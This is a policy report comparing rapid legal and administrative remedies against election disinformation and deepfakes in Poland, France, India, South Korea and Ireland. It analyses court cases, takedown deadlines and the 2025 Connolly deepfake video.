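The best-documented case concerns a printed newsletter, and the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Staniszewski v. Poland* (2021) gives the date of each step. Jan Staniszewski edited the free newsletter in the municipality of Bulkowo and distributed 2,000 copies of each issue. In September and October 2014 he used it to attack the mayor, who was standing for re-election on 16 November. He wrote that the municipality owed 10 million złoty, when it owed about 7.8 million, and that the mayor had more than 40 hectares of farmland, when he had 19.

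The mayor applied to the regional court on Tuesday 21 October. A clerk notified Staniszewski at 10:45 that morning and emailed him the papers at 12:09, for a hearing at 9:00 the next day. On the day of the hearing, the court banned the claims, ordered the seizure of both issues, and required a correction, an apology and a payment of 10,000 złoty to charity. Staniszewski appealed on 23 October and lost on Monday 27 October.

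The first ruling took about a day, but the appeal took four days, including a weekend, instead of one. The case still ended 20 days before the vote. The mayor had waited 11 days after the second issue before applying, a longer delay than the court's.

The European Court of Human Rights found no violation of Staniszewski's right to free speech. The mayor had produced evidence that the statements were false. Staniszewski had offered none in reply and did not dispute on appeal that they were false. One day's notice was short, but he could have looked for a lawyer in that time. Debts and landholdings are easy to check, as was the list of candidates in Buenos Aires.

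The timetable is much tighter at the end of a campaign. Poland votes on a Sunday and bans campaigning from the start of Saturday. If a candidate applied on Friday evening, the first ruling would be due on Saturday evening, during the electoral silence. In *Summary Judicial Proceedings as a Measure for Electoral Disinformation*, Krzywoń (2021) argues that the law should state whether a defendant may publish a correction during that period. He concedes that the procedure is too slow to counter a false report, spread hours before voting, that polling stations are closed.

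### Anonymous posts and foreign platforms

The Polish procedure works best against a defendant whom the court can summon. Krzywoń contrasts it with the French procedure, which targets the spread of a claim and does not require a known author. Augustyniak and colleagues add that in Poland, people who campaign independently of a committee do not have to label their material, so candidates struggle to identify them in time.

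A campaign to recall Kraków's mayor involved AI-generated videos and a false claim by a named politician. Radio Kraków's *AI miesza w referendum w Krakowie* reported that AI videos had insulted city councillors, including one that portrayed Alicja Szczepańska as a vulgar alcoholic. The police were handling complaints about the videos, but they kept circulating. It is not known whether anyone identified the makers.

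In the same campaign, Szczęsny Filipiak, a local party leader, said in a social media video that the referendum's organisers had been convicted of offences including beating women. One of them, Wojciech Jakubowski, sued him under a parallel fast procedure for referendums. According to Radio Kraków's *Sąd nakazał przeprosiny szefowi krakowskiej KO*, the court banned Filipiak from republishing the video, ordered a correction and an apology in the press and online, and made him pay 3,000 złoty. Jakubowski knew whom to sue, and the court had jurisdiction over Filipiak.

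Polish courts have also used the procedure against a website's host. Drzewicki's *Case Jezior v. Poland* discusses how they held a man responsible for comments readers had left on his blog. The Strasbourg court found in 2020 that this violated his freedom of expression. As Krzywoń explains, he was only an intermediary and had taken adequate steps to detect illegal comments. The ruling does not bar courts from merely ordering a platform to delete a particular post.

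Article 111 sets no special deadline for platforms, and there is no known order under it against a foreign platform. Krzywoń treats quick enforcement of such orders abroad as an open problem.

Few disputes about online campaigning reach a Polish court. Augustyniak and colleagues searched more than two million court decisions and found 136 cases on digital electioneering, mostly around the local elections of 2014 and 2018. They hypothesized that social media moves too fast for a court-ordered correction to seem worthwhile, so politicians respond to attacks with attacks of their own. This would explain the low number, but so would candidates being unable to identify who had posted the material.

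### What went wrong when courts ruled in a day

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Kwiecień v. Poland* (2007) concerned an open letter that Leszek Kwiecień wrote before the local elections of 11 October 1998. In it, he urged S.L., the head of his district office, to withdraw as a candidate. He accused S.L. of incompetence and of breaking the law in planning disputes.

S.L. applied on 6 October under the law that preceded Article 111, and the court ruled for him at about 14:00 the next day. It ordered Kwiecień to publish a correction, apologise, and pay 10,000 złoty to S.L. and another 10,000 to a charity. Each payment was the legal maximum, and together they were more than 16 times the average monthly wage.

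Kwiecień had documents showing that higher authorities had overturned some of the office's decisions, but neither Polish court examined them sufficiently. The courts also treated everything in the letter as a statement of fact, although the claim that S.L. did his job "ineptly" was an opinion with some basis. Kwiecień did not see the case file until midday on 8 October, about two hours before his deadline to appeal. The court of appeal dismissed his appeal on 12 October, the day after S.L. lost the election.

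The European Court of Human Rights found that Poland had violated the defendant's freedom of expression. It accepted that a fast procedure serves fair elections, but held that speed must not unduly reduce the defendant's procedural rights. It noted that the Polish appeal court could have dropped the case after the vote, since S.L. could still bring an ordinary lawsuit. In the United States, an appeals court struck down the Ohio law behind that state's expedited panel.

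Polish courts repeated several of these mistakes in *Kita v. Poland* (2008). Krzywoń recounts that they again failed to separate facts from opinions. The first ruling came almost three weeks after the election and the appeal ruling eight months after it, so the defendant faced a hurried procedure that could no longer help voters.

Zenon Brzeziński, a council candidate, handed out a brochure outside a church. It criticised the mayor's handling of water contracts and a councillor's links to a public subsidy. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Affaire Brzeziński c. Pologne* (2019), a court phoned him at 10:30 on Friday 27 October 2006 and summoned him to a hearing three hours later.

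Brzeziński did not attend and later said he had been ill and could not find transport in three hours. The court heard witnesses and ruled without him. It banned the brochure and ordered him to apologise on the front pages of two local newspapers and pay 5,000 złoty to charity.

He received the written decision on 31 October, a day after the deadline for appealing. He had faxed an appeal before the deadline without having read the decision, but the regional court wrongly rejected the appeal as late. By the time the court of appeal corrected that error and dismissed the appeal on its merits, five months had passed since the election.

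The European Court of Human Rights ruled for Brzeziński mainly because the Polish courts had required him to prove his claims, when they should have asked only whether he had taken proper care to check them. It added that the combined penalties could discourage people like him from joining local political debate. It did not blame the authorities alone for the missed hearing.

Taken together, these judgments set out how a court should handle such a case even when it has only a day:

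- It examines the defendant's evidence and gives both sides a fair chance to present their case.
- It separates facts, which evidence can prove or disprove, from opinions.
- It does not demand proof of truth from someone who took proper care in a debate of public interest.
- It delivers the written decision before the time to appeal runs out.
- It keeps the total penalty in proportion to the harm.

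The rule on proper care matters for deepfakes because a person can share a convincing fake in good faith. Krzywoń argues that an order to take down false content before the vote is compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, but that financial penalties need stricter scrutiny. A court could therefore stop a fake from spreading without punishing people who shared it in good faith.

These safeguards came too late for the defendants. Kwiecień waited more than eight years for the judgment in his favour and Brzeziński almost 13, so neither judgment could help them reach voters before the election.

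### France's 48-hour procedure

France's December 2018 law against the manipulation of information added Article L163-2 to the electoral code. The article covers presidential, parliamentary and European elections and national referendums, but not municipal elections. It applies from three months before the first day of the month of the vote.

In France, prosecutors, candidates, parties and anyone else with a legal interest can apply for a court order. The list of eligible applicants is much longer than Poland's. The order goes to the company hosting the content or, failing that, to internet providers, so the applicant does not have to find the author. A court in Paris hears all the cases and must rule within 48 hours. If there is an appeal, the appeal court must rule within 48 hours of receiving it.

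The applicant must show that a factual claim is inaccurate or misleading and could distort the coming vote. The claim must also be spreading deliberately, on a massive scale, and by artificial or automated means. "Artificial" refers to how the claim spreads, not how it was made, so an AI-generated video that real supporters choose to share does not meet this condition. A lie typed by a person could meet it if thousands of automated accounts repeat it.

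The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws before they take effect, narrowed the procedure further on 20 December 2018. It excluded opinions, parodies, partial inaccuracies and simple exaggerations, and limited the law to claims that can be objectively shown to be false. It also required both the falsity and the risk to the vote to be "manifest", or obvious.

### The 2019 decision on Twitter

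On 1 May 2019 France's interior minister, Christophe Castaner, tweeted that people had attacked the Pitié-Salpêtrière hospital in Paris and assaulted its staff. Demonstrators had entered the hospital's grounds during a May Day march, but videos and witnesses soon contradicted the claim of an attack. Two Communist politicians, the MEP Marie-Pierre Vieu and the senator Pierre Ouzoulias, asked the Paris court to make Twitter remove the tweet before the European election of 26 May.

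The court rejected the application on 17 May. It found that the tweet exaggerated a real event, so the claim was not obviously false. The applicants had not shown that bots or paid promotion had spread the tweet. The court also saw no obvious risk to the vote, because the press had quickly challenged Castaner's account and voters could compare the different versions.

Twitter's Irish subsidiary joined the proceedings voluntarily and the judge ordered nothing, so the case did not show whether the court could force a foreign company to act within hours.

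### Why the French law has produced so few cases

There is no known later order under Article L163-2, probably in large part because the article requires the spread to be artificial or automated. A candidate can see that a post is popular, but the platform holds most of the data that would show whether bots or paid accounts made it popular. The candidate has to produce that evidence in a case that lasts two days.

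A complaint about the Slovak clip would probably have failed because there was no proof that its spread was automated, and the clip was not obviously false. The fake Macri video in Buenos Aires was easy to disprove, but complainants would still have had to prove that its spread was artificial.

Under the reasoning of the 2019 decision, a successful public denial also weakens an applicant's case for removal. A candidate's best response to a fake is usually to expose it at once and get journalists to report that it is false, but the better this works, the less obvious the risk to the vote becomes.

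If a judge refuses an order because the claim is not obviously false, the person who posted it can present the refusal as evidence that it is true. A candidate may prefer an ordinary suit for defamation or invasion of privacy, or a complaint to the platform. Since 2024, French criminal law has also prohibited publishing AI-generated images or speech of a person without their consent, unless the use of AI is obvious or stated. A prosecution is unlikely to finish before a vote, but it does not require evidence of bots.

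The lack of orders may reflect the law's narrow scope rather than its failure. Parliament aimed it at large coordinated campaigns, which are rarer than ordinary political falsehoods, and the Council's conditions prevent its use against exaggeration and satire. But a candidate facing a single convincing deepfake can expect little help from it.

### The trade between speed and certainty

A judge who must rule within 24 or 48 hours may still be unsure whether a recording is fake, which limits the cases the judge can safely decide. Suppose the judge thinks the recording is fake with probability p, removing a fake does an amount of good B, and removing a genuine recording does an amount of harm C. Removal does more good than harm on average if pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(B + C). If removing a genuine recording does three times as much harm as removing a fake does good, the judge should be more than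 75% sure that the recording is fake before ordering its removal.

The deadline affects this formula indirectly, by limiting how sure the judge can become. In one day, a judge may be able to use a land register to become nearly certain how many hectares a mayor owns, but may learn little about an anonymous voice recording. The less time a court has, the more it should confine its orders to falsehoods that are obvious or easy to check.

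Waiting for better evidence reduces B, the benefit of removing a fake, because people keep watching it in the meantime. If B has halved, the judge in the example needs to be about 86% sure instead of 75%. On Instagram, a removal 24 hours after posting can still prevent about 44% of views, but a removal after 48 hours can prevent only about 19%. On Facebook, a removal at either time prevents almost no views, so France's extra day makes little difference there.

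The Polish courts increased the harm a mistaken ruling could do when they added large payments and front-page apologies to a ban. A judge who orders only a temporary removal can reasonably act on less certainty, although even a temporary removal may last until after the vote.

Polish courts must rule within 24 hours, and the legal test is loose because the information need only be untrue. The Strasbourg judgments have tightened that test case by case. French courts have 48 hours, and the claim must be obviously false. It must also have been spread artificially, a condition unrelated to whether it is true.

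A law could combine Poland's 24-hour deadline with France's requirement that the content be obviously false, and drop France's condition that it be spread artificially. Such a law would work against a fake withdrawal announcement like the one in Buenos Aires, but not against a fabricated private conversation, because a judge could not responsibly rule within a day that the conversation was obviously fake.

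### Timelines of the Polish and French procedures

| Event | Poland: legal deadline | Bulkowo newsletter, 2014 | France: legal deadline | Castaner's tweet, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First publication | Not applicable | 10 September and 10 October | Not applicable | 1 May |
| Complaint | Start of the 24 hours | 21 October | Start of the 48 hours | May |
| First ruling | 24 hours after the complaint | 22 October, order granted | 48 hours after the complaint | 17 May, order refused |
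| Appeal ruling | 24 hours after the appeal | 27 October, appeal dismissed | 48 hours after the appeal | None known |
| Removal | No separate deadline | Seizure ordered; date carried out not known | Set by the judge | None ordered |
| Polling | Not applicable | 16 November | Not applicable | 26 May |

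## Removal orders without a judge in India and South Korea

In India and South Korea, officials can order a platform to remove election material without going to court, whereas even Poland's 24-hour procedure requires a judge's decision. The person who posted it usually has no chance to respond first, and any review by a judge may come long after the vote.

### India's three-hour deadlines

The Election Commission of India, which runs national and state elections, first set a removal deadline for political parties. Its *ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms* (2024) told them not to publish deepfakes and to remove any within three hours of learning about them. Parties also had to warn the member responsible and report fake accounts to the platforms. The instruction came on 6 May, after two of the seven rounds of voting in that year's general election. It set no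 penalty and did not cover ordinary users.

In October 2025 the Commission began requiring parties to keep records of who made their AI-generated campaign material and when, according to Storyboard18's *ECI cracks down on Deepfakes, mandates labeling of AI generated election campaign*. The three-hour deadline still covered only official party accounts, so it did not apply to fakes posted anonymously.

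The national IT rules apply to platforms, so they cover such fakes. On 10 February 2026 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) cut the time platforms have to obey a removal order from 36 hours to three. A correction in the official gazette confirms the notification's date and number, G.S.R. 120(E) (MeitY, 2026). The change took effect on 20 February (ThePrint, *36-hr takedown window cut to 3 hrs*, 2026), 23 days before the Commission announced elections in Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu, West Bengal and Puducherry. The ministry had published draft rules in October 2025, but they did not include the shorter deadline, according to Telecom Live's *Social media firms must remove ‘unlawful , hurtful’ content within three hours*, so nobody could comment on it in advance.

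According to MeitY's FAQ, *IT Act & Rules*, a platform has three hours to disable unlawful material after it receives a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised officer, who in the police must be at least a deputy inspector general. The rule applies to all kinds of unlawful content, whether or not AI made it. A separate two-hour deadline covers complaints about morphed images and impersonation, so a candidate shown in a deepfake can apparently complain directly to the platform.

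Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act protects platforms from liability for what their users post, much as Section 230 does in the United States. But a platform in India can lose this protection if it ignores an official notice that a post is unlawful, which gives it a reason to comply.

Section 69A of the same act provides a more formal procedure for the central government to order blocking on specified grounds (Hindustan Times, *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained*, 2026). Separate rules from 2009 add procedural safeguards. Officials send Section 79 notices through Sahyog, an online portal set up by the Home Ministry's cybercrime centre. More bodies are using Section 79 powers, and in May 2026 the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting (2026) published its own notification on who may send these notices.

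How much the shorter deadline helps depends on how quickly an officer sends a notice, and the rules set no deadline for that. If the notice goes out the moment a fake appears and the platform takes the full three hours, removal would prevent about 30% of the views on Facebook and 90% on Instagram, based on the half-lives that Schneider and Rizoiu cite. Under the old 36-hour deadline, it would have prevented almost none on Facebook and 29% on Instagram. If the notice arrives 12 hours after the post, removal three hours later would prevent only 0.3% of the views on Facebook and 59% on Instagram.

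### The 2026 state elections

The Election Commission of India's *General Elections and bye-elections 2026* (2026), dated 19 April, reported that officials had acted on more than 11,000 posts since 15 March, or over 300 a day. The posts included breaches of the campaign code, threats to public order and false claims about the voting process. "Acted on" could mean a removal, a police case, a clarification or a rebuttal. The Commission published no breakdown of these actions, so it is not known how many AI-generated posts platforms removed or how long the removals took.

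The Commission also reported that its complaints app had received 323,099 complaints and that officials had resolved 96% of them within 100 minutes. These figures are weak evidence of how fast officials act on deepfakes, because the app takes complaints about any breach of the campaign code, and officials can resolve a complaint without removing anything.

Outside monitors found plenty of material that the rules had not stopped. The Quint's fact-checkers identified at least 19 unlabelled AI-generated election videos between January and April, several shared by official party accounts. In Assam, a Netherlands-based campaign group, the Foundation Diaspora in Action for Human Rights and Democracy, classified 432 posts as probably AI-generated and counted 45.4 million views. It also listed 119 alleged breaches of the campaign code and said the authorities had acted on none of them. The group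 used its own method to detect AI, and some of the posts predated the official campaign, so its figures are not directly comparable with the Commission's 11,000.

### The Election Commission's letter in Kerala

The best-documented removal of the 2026 campaign involved a genuine document. On 21 March the Commission emailed parties in Kerala a copy of a 2019 letter about candidates' criminal records. The copy carried the seal of the Kerala branch of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), India's ruling party. When pictures of it spread online on 23 March, opposition parties questioned the Commission's neutrality.

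The Commission called it a "purely clerical error" that day and withdrew the document. It said that the BJP had attached a photocopy of the letter to a query, and that staff had forwarded the photocopy to other parties without noticing the seal.

On Tuesday the Kerala police ordered platforms to remove posts about the letter, including some by journalists and opposition politicians, according to Scroll's *Kerala Police orders social media platforms to remove posts carrying EC letter* (2026). The police said the posts "blatantly insult" the Commission and threaten public order. They warned that platforms that refused would be liable for abetment. X notified several users of the order, and Instagram blocked one of Scroll's posts within India. It is not known how many other posts were taken down.

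The order came quickly, about a day after the row began, but it is hard to justify. The letter was real, and the Commission had already admitted sending it. Kerala's police were reporting to the Commission during the campaign, so they were removing criticism of the body supervising them. The journalists learned of the complaint only when the platforms passed it on. At a short hearing, they could have pointed out that the letter was authentic.

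The police replied that people were using the withdrawn letter to spread false allegations about the election. Some posts may well have claimed more than the facts supported, since a misplaced seal does not prove that a party controls an electoral authority. But the dispute is over what to infer from a true fact, and the European Court of Human Rights faulted Polish courts for a similar failure to separate facts from opinions. The Commission's explanation was already public when the police acted, and officials could have asked platforms to show it beside the posts.

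### X's challenge and the wait for a ruling

X Corp. asked the Karnataka High Court to strike down the Sahyog system. The company argued that officers could order blocking only under Section 69A, with the safeguards in the 2009 rules, and that Section 79 gave them no separate power to do so.

Justice M. Nagaprasanna rejected the challenge on 24 September 2025. In his 351-page judgment, he called the portal "an instrument of public good". Anand, Bhatnagar and Dubey explain in *Due Diligence over Due Process?* that the court treated the removal rule as a valid duty of care for platforms and found it neither vague nor arbitrary. A columnist objected in The Leaflet's *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC’s decision upholding Sahyog portal* that the court acknowledged the constitutional limits on restricting speech but did not seriously apply them.

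The court also held that X, as a foreign company, cannot claim the free-speech rights in Article 19 of the constitution, which belong only to Indian citizens, according to SFLC.in, a digital rights group. This makes removals harder to contest, because the platform that receives the notice and employs the lawyers cannot rely on those rights. An Indian user could rely on them but may find out only after the post has been removed.

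X appealed and told the court that it had received 29,118 government removal requests in the first half of 2025 and complied with 26,641 of them, or 91.49%. LexisNexis' *X Corp challenges legality of ‘Sahyog’ portal takedown process before Karnataka HC* reports that the company gave these figures to rebut the judge's finding that it meant to defy Indian law. The figures do not show that nine in ten requests were justified, because a platform risks liability if it refuses a valid notice but little more than an annoyed user if it removes a lawful post. They also predate the three-hour deadline, which gives platforms less time to examine each request.

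No higher court ruled before the 2026 state elections. In March, the Karnataka court asked the government to respond to X's appeal (James 2026, *Karnataka High Court Issues Notice*). On 22 July, the Supreme Court halted that appeal and three related cases while it considered the government's request that the Supreme Court hear them itself (Bar & Bench, *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*). The comedian Kunal Kamra had filed one of those three in Mumbai in February, and on 11 September the Bombay High Court postponed it indefinitely (Free Press Journal, *Bombay HC Adjourns Kunal Kamra’s Plea Against Sahyog Portal Sine Die*). The portal has kept operating in the meantime. X was also asking the Gujarat High Court to change a direction that it join the portal (LiveLaw 2026, *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction*).

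People can also ask a High Court to order the removal of individual posts. In August 2026 the Bombay High Court told X, Meta and Google to remove defamatory deepfakes of Nitin Gadkari, the road transport minister, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Bombay HC Directs X, Meta, Google To Take Down Defamatory AI Deepfakes* (2026). A candidate could ask for the same kind of order, though this case did not concern an election. A court order takes longer than an official notice because someone has to prepare a petition and a judge has to hear it.

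Getting material restored can take even longer. The satirist Kumar Nayan, known for the X account "Nehr Who", challenged the account's blocking in the Delhi High Court. Thapliyal (2026), in *Delhi High Court Seeks Centre's Stand On 'Nehr Who' Plea*, reported on 10 September that the court had asked the government for its position. X had blocked the account by then, and the outcome of the case is not known.

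### The government's safeguards

The government says it has already dealt with the risk of abuse. MeitY's *Government notifies amendments to Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, 2021* describes changes in force since 15 November 2025 as making removals transparent, proportionate and accountable. Notices must give reasons and come from senior officers, and a more senior official reviews them every month. This review could correct a pattern of bad notices, but the reviewer works for the same government. A post removed in the last week of a campaign also might not be reviewed until after the election.

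The requirement for a senior officer may not always be followed. Sachin Gupta, a freelance journalist, received two notices through X in 2026, one over a video of a Hindu activist announcing a ritual at an Islamic seminary and the other over pilgrims blocking a highway. Gupta told Singh (2026), in *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*, that police inspectors had sent both notices and that senior officers in the two districts said they knew nothing about them. An inspector ranks well below a deputy inspector general. An authorised officer might have approved the notices and had an inspector send them, but the senior officers Gupta contacted should then have been able to confirm this.

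Someone can also forge a notice. In November 2026, X told the Delhi High Court that someone had faked notices from the Delhi police seeking the removal of accounts belonging to SFLC.in and the Internet Freedom Foundation, another digital rights group. The court noted this and closed the case, according to Hindustan Times' *Notices purportedly issued at police’s behest for takedown of IFF, SFLC accounts* (2026). A campaign could use the same trick to silence an opponent just before a vote, and a platform with three hours to comply has little time to check who sent a notice.

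Disputes over content removals have continued since the state elections. In October 2026, protesters in Delhi demanded the resignation of the Chief Election Commissioner over alleged mass deletions from the electoral rolls. SFLC.in's *Silencing Digital Dissent* (2026) documented restrictions on posts about the protests by journalists, opposition politicians and others. A senior MeitY official responded that the ministry was not issuing takedown orders (Hindustan Times, *Takedown orders not issued by Meity*, 2026). That may be true, but police forces and other ministries can also send notices, so the denial does not establish who was responsible. The government presents the short deadlines as protection against deepfakes (IANS, *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown*, 2026), but the power behind them also extends to ordinary political criticism.

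### South Korea's 90-day ban

South Korea has a rule specifically for deepfakes, Article 82-8 of its Public Official Election Act. Since 29 January 2024, it has banned making or sharing AI-generated audio, images and video that are hard to distinguish from reality, if they are for election campaigning in the 90 days before a vote. Offenders face up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 to 50 million won. Earlier in a campaign, the same material is lawful if it carries a label. Brazil's ban on new synthetic content covers only the three days before voting ends.

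During the 90 days, a label is no defence, and material does not have to be false or show a real person to break the law. For example, a realistic AI newsreader praising a candidate can be illegal. An obvious cartoon is allowed because nobody would mistake it for reality, but the article has no separate exception for realistic satire. Officials do not have to decide whether the material is false, a question that took up much of the argument in the Polish cases, but they do have to decide whether AI made it, whether it looks real and whether it amounts to campaigning.

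The National Election Commission enforces the ban itself. For the 2024 general election, it assigned about 70 people to search for violations. Staff first look and listen for signs of AI, then run detection software, and consult outside experts if they are still unsure. In 2025, the commission also used a detection model from the National Forensic Service. These tools can help establish how a video was made, but not whether it was campaigning or commentary.

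Under Article 82-4 of the same act, an election commission that finds unlawful material online can ask the website or service provider to delete it or restrict access. Although the law calls this a request, the recipient must comply without delay, and no judge has to approve it. The provider can object within three days of the request, and the person who posted the material can object within three days of its removal. Both must file their objections with the commission that made the request. Someone whose post is removed on the last weekend of a campaign could object in time and still not get an answer until after the polls close.

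South Korea's election commission found 129 violations in the first 19 days of the ban and 388 by the end of the campaign for the general election of 10 April 2024. It found 10,510 for the presidential election of 3 June 2025, about 27 times as many. The vote came 60 days after the Constitutional Court removed President Yoon Suk Yeol from office, so if the count covers those 60 days, the commission handled about 175 items a day. Better AI video tools probably explain much of the rise, though better detection would also have increased the count. No total is known for the local elections of 3 June 2026.

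Very few items seem to have led to criminal cases. During the 2025 campaign, the commission referred at least three people to investigators over deepfakes. It is not known how many of them prosecutors charged, how many prosecutions came from the other two elections, or how long removal took on average in any of the three.

The best argument for letting officials act alone is the volume of material. With 175 items a day, a court would need 29 hours of hearings daily even if each took only ten minutes. But the volume also leaves staff little time for each decision, and with so few prosecutions, judges rarely examine whether the commission was right. The commission's composition offers some protection. The president, the National Assembly and the chief justice each choose three of its nine members, so the government of the day does not control it the way a minister controls a department.

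### The edited Yoon speech

The most disputed removal of the 2024 campaign, which the election commission did not order, was of a 46-second video posted on TikTok in late 2023. In it, Yoon, then president, seemed to confess that his government was incompetent and corrupt. The maker had rearranged clips of a genuine television speech from Yoon's 2022 campaign. The video's title called it an imagined confession.

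The video spread widely in February 2024, and the Seoul police asked the Korea Communications Standards Commission, which reviews online content, to have it blocked. The commission held an emergency meeting on 23 February, 47 days before the general election, and told platforms to block the video, saying it could cause social unrest. The deepfake ban probably did not apply, since the footage was real and only the editing was deceptive, so officials used a broader power with a vaguer test.

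Critics called the video satire and pointed to its title. The president's office answered that copies were circulating without the title, so viewers could not tell that the confession was invented. The office had a fair point about those copies, because a rearranged speech can mislead as effectively as an AI-generated one. Its argument is much weaker for the labelled original, which an order could have left online.

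The urgency is also doubtful. The video had been available for months, Yoon was not a candidate in the April election, and nearly seven weeks remained for the government to answer it. A judge could have heard both sides within that time and distinguished the labelled version from the copies. Yoon had the most to gain from the removal, and as president he formally appointed the members of the standards commission.

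### Timelines of the Indian and South Korean cases

| Event | India: Election Commission letter, 2026 | South Korea: edited Yoon speech, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| First post | By 23 March; exact hour not known | Late 2023, on TikTok |
| Official explanation or denial | 23 March, by the Election Commission | February 2024, by the president's office |
| Complaint | Not known | February 2024, by the Seoul police; exact hour not known |
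| Order | 24 March, by the Kerala police | 23 February, by the standards commission |
| Removal | At least one Instagram post blocked in India; total and hours not known | Time and number of copies removed not known |
| Court review before the vote | None known | None known |
| Polling | April 2026 | 10 April 2024 |

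## The fake withdrawal video in Ireland's 2025 presidential election

Late on Tuesday 21 October 2025, three days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin appeared on Facebook showing the favourite, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. Ireland's Electoral Commission could only ask the platforms to remove it, whereas officials in India or South Korea could have ordered them to. Meta took the video down, apparently the next morning, but X left copies up with a label.

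### The night of 21 October

The video imitated the evening news of RTÉ, the public broadcaster. An AI-generated version of the newsreader Sharon Ní Bheoláin announced the withdrawal, and a fake Connolly confirmed it "with great regret". A fake political correspondent then said that Friday's election was cancelled and that Connolly's rival, Heather Humphreys, would become president automatically. According to EDMO Ireland, the Irish branch of the EU-funded European Digital Media Observatory, which studies disinformation, the video appeared after that evening's televised debate.

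The video came from a Facebook account named "RTÉ News AI". The Journal's *Convincing AI-generated videos and images are flooding social media* reported that the page described itself as "NOT The Real RTE News!" People who saw only a shared copy of the video would have missed that notice.

Art O'Leary, the Electoral Commission's chief executive, later told a parliamentary committee that his office had spotted the video at 22:30 and contacted Meta before midnight, and that Meta had suspended the account by the time people got up (Irish Examiner's *Stopping deepfake videos from going viral is like 'whack-a-mole'*). RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'* quotes him as saying "we caught it within minutes of it appearing online". But The Irish Times reported that the video stayed up for almost 12 hours and drew almost 30,000 views and nearly 200 shares.

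Both accounts can be true, because O'Leary was describing how long the office took to find the video and the newspaper was describing how long it stayed online. If the video went up shortly before 22:30 and stayed online for 12 hours, it would have come down at about 10:00 on Wednesday. Meta would then have taken about ten hours to act on the Electoral Commission's report.

Accounts differ on when Meta removed the page and what prompted it to act. RTÉ's *AI-generated deepfake videos target presidential election* dated the removal to Tuesday, which is hard to reconcile with 12 hours online. The Irish Times wrote that Meta removed the account after the Irish Independent, another newspaper, contacted the company, while the Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'* credited the Electoral Commission. If the newspaper prompted the removal, the official channel worked less well than O'Leary suggested.

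The overnight delay probably mattered more than the time taken to find the video. If views followed Facebook's half-life of 105 minutes, about 55% were still to come at midnight, but only about 1% at 10:00. Removing the video at midnight would then have prevented roughly 16,000 of the 30,000 views. The true number may be higher, since many people were asleep and first saw the video in the morning.

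### Thirty thousand views or 160,000

Some reports gave the video a much higher view count. The Journal's *Connolly slams 'malicious' AI-generated deepfake claiming she dropped out of Presidential race* reported more than 160,000 views on Facebook. But the Irish Independent, as quoted in Briefly's *Catherine Connolly files complaint to Electoral Commission over viral AI deepfake videos*, gave that figure as the total for a series of fake RTÉ bulletins over several days. The lower figure is therefore the better estimate of the withdrawal video's Facebook views, but it excludes X, where the Irish Examiner also reported tens of thousands of views.

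Facebook had time to notice the account from the other videos in the series. On 17 October, the account had posted a fake bulletin claiming that 56% of the first ballots counted were spoiled. In another, the chair of the National Women's Council appeared to say that Connolly belonged in a nursing home. Some of the videos had been on YouTube for more than a month, with only hundreds of views. Ciarán O'Connor of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, told RTÉ that YouTube, unlike Facebook, had labelled such videos as synthetic.

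The withdrawal video was still on YouTube on Wednesday morning. YouTube later closed the channel for impersonation. X kept the video up and labelled it "manipulated media", according to RTÉ's *Meta removes AI videos spreading Áras election misinformation*. O'Leary acknowledged in November that the video had stayed online (The Irish Times' *AI likely to be used to organise and undermine next general election* (2025)).

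On Wednesday afternoon, after Facebook had removed the video, Connolly denied that she had withdrawn. Osborne reported in *Deepfake AI video 'disgraceful attempt to mislead voters', Connolly says* that Connolly said she was "absolutely still a candidate" and that her campaign had complained to the platforms and the Electoral Commission. Ireland has no electoral silence for candidates, so she was allowed to keep answering the claim until the vote, unlike Michal Šimečka in Slovakia.

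### What each authority could do

The Electoral Reform Act 2022 was supposed to let Ireland's Electoral Commission, established in 2023, monitor and investigate platforms during campaigns. Part 5 of the act would also make platforms notify it of disinformation, according to the law firm A&L Goodbody. The government has never brought these provisions into force. One reason is that the European Commission objected to them, as McCann FitzGerald's *The Electoral Reform Act 2022* explains. ODIHR, the OSCE's election-monitoring office, reports in *Ireland, Presidential Election, 24 October 2025* (2026) that the European Commission was concerned the provisions might conflict with the EU's Digital Services Act.

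The Electoral Commission therefore relied on a voluntary 2024 agreement with the platforms, which gave it direct reporting channels. When a member of parliament asked whether stronger powers would have let the office get ahead of the video, O'Leary replied that nobody knows where the next fake will come from. That is a good point about detection, but detection took only minutes, and a binding deadline could have shortened the ten hours that Meta apparently took afterwards.

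The media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, supervises how platforms behave. Its chair, Jeremy Godfrey, told the committee that its role was to find out whether the platforms had acted appropriately, not to ask for a removal. The regulator contacted Meta about the video and reminded it of its legal duties. It can investigate and fine companies, but it cannot give a candidate an immediate remedy. ODIHR found that the regulator had not reported opening any formal investigation or issuing any compliance notice in 2024 or during the 2025 campaign.

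The European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act for the largest platforms (Coimisiún na Meán, 2025). The act requires these companies to assess and reduce risks to elections across their services, but it does not give the Commission a quick way to remove a single video. Building a case about a company's systems takes months or years. Eleven days after Romania's presidential election was annulled, The Irish Times' *Coimisiún na Meán to play key role in European Commission case* (2024) reported on an investigation into whether TikTok had managed such risks properly.

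Connolly could have tried a private lawsuit, but a lawyer quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *Connolly deepfake highlights gap in law* (2025) said Irish law did not fully protect a person's voice, image and likeness. A bill introduced earlier that year would create such protection. Even with a clear right to sue, she would have faced an anonymous poster, and there is no public record of anyone identifying the video's makers.

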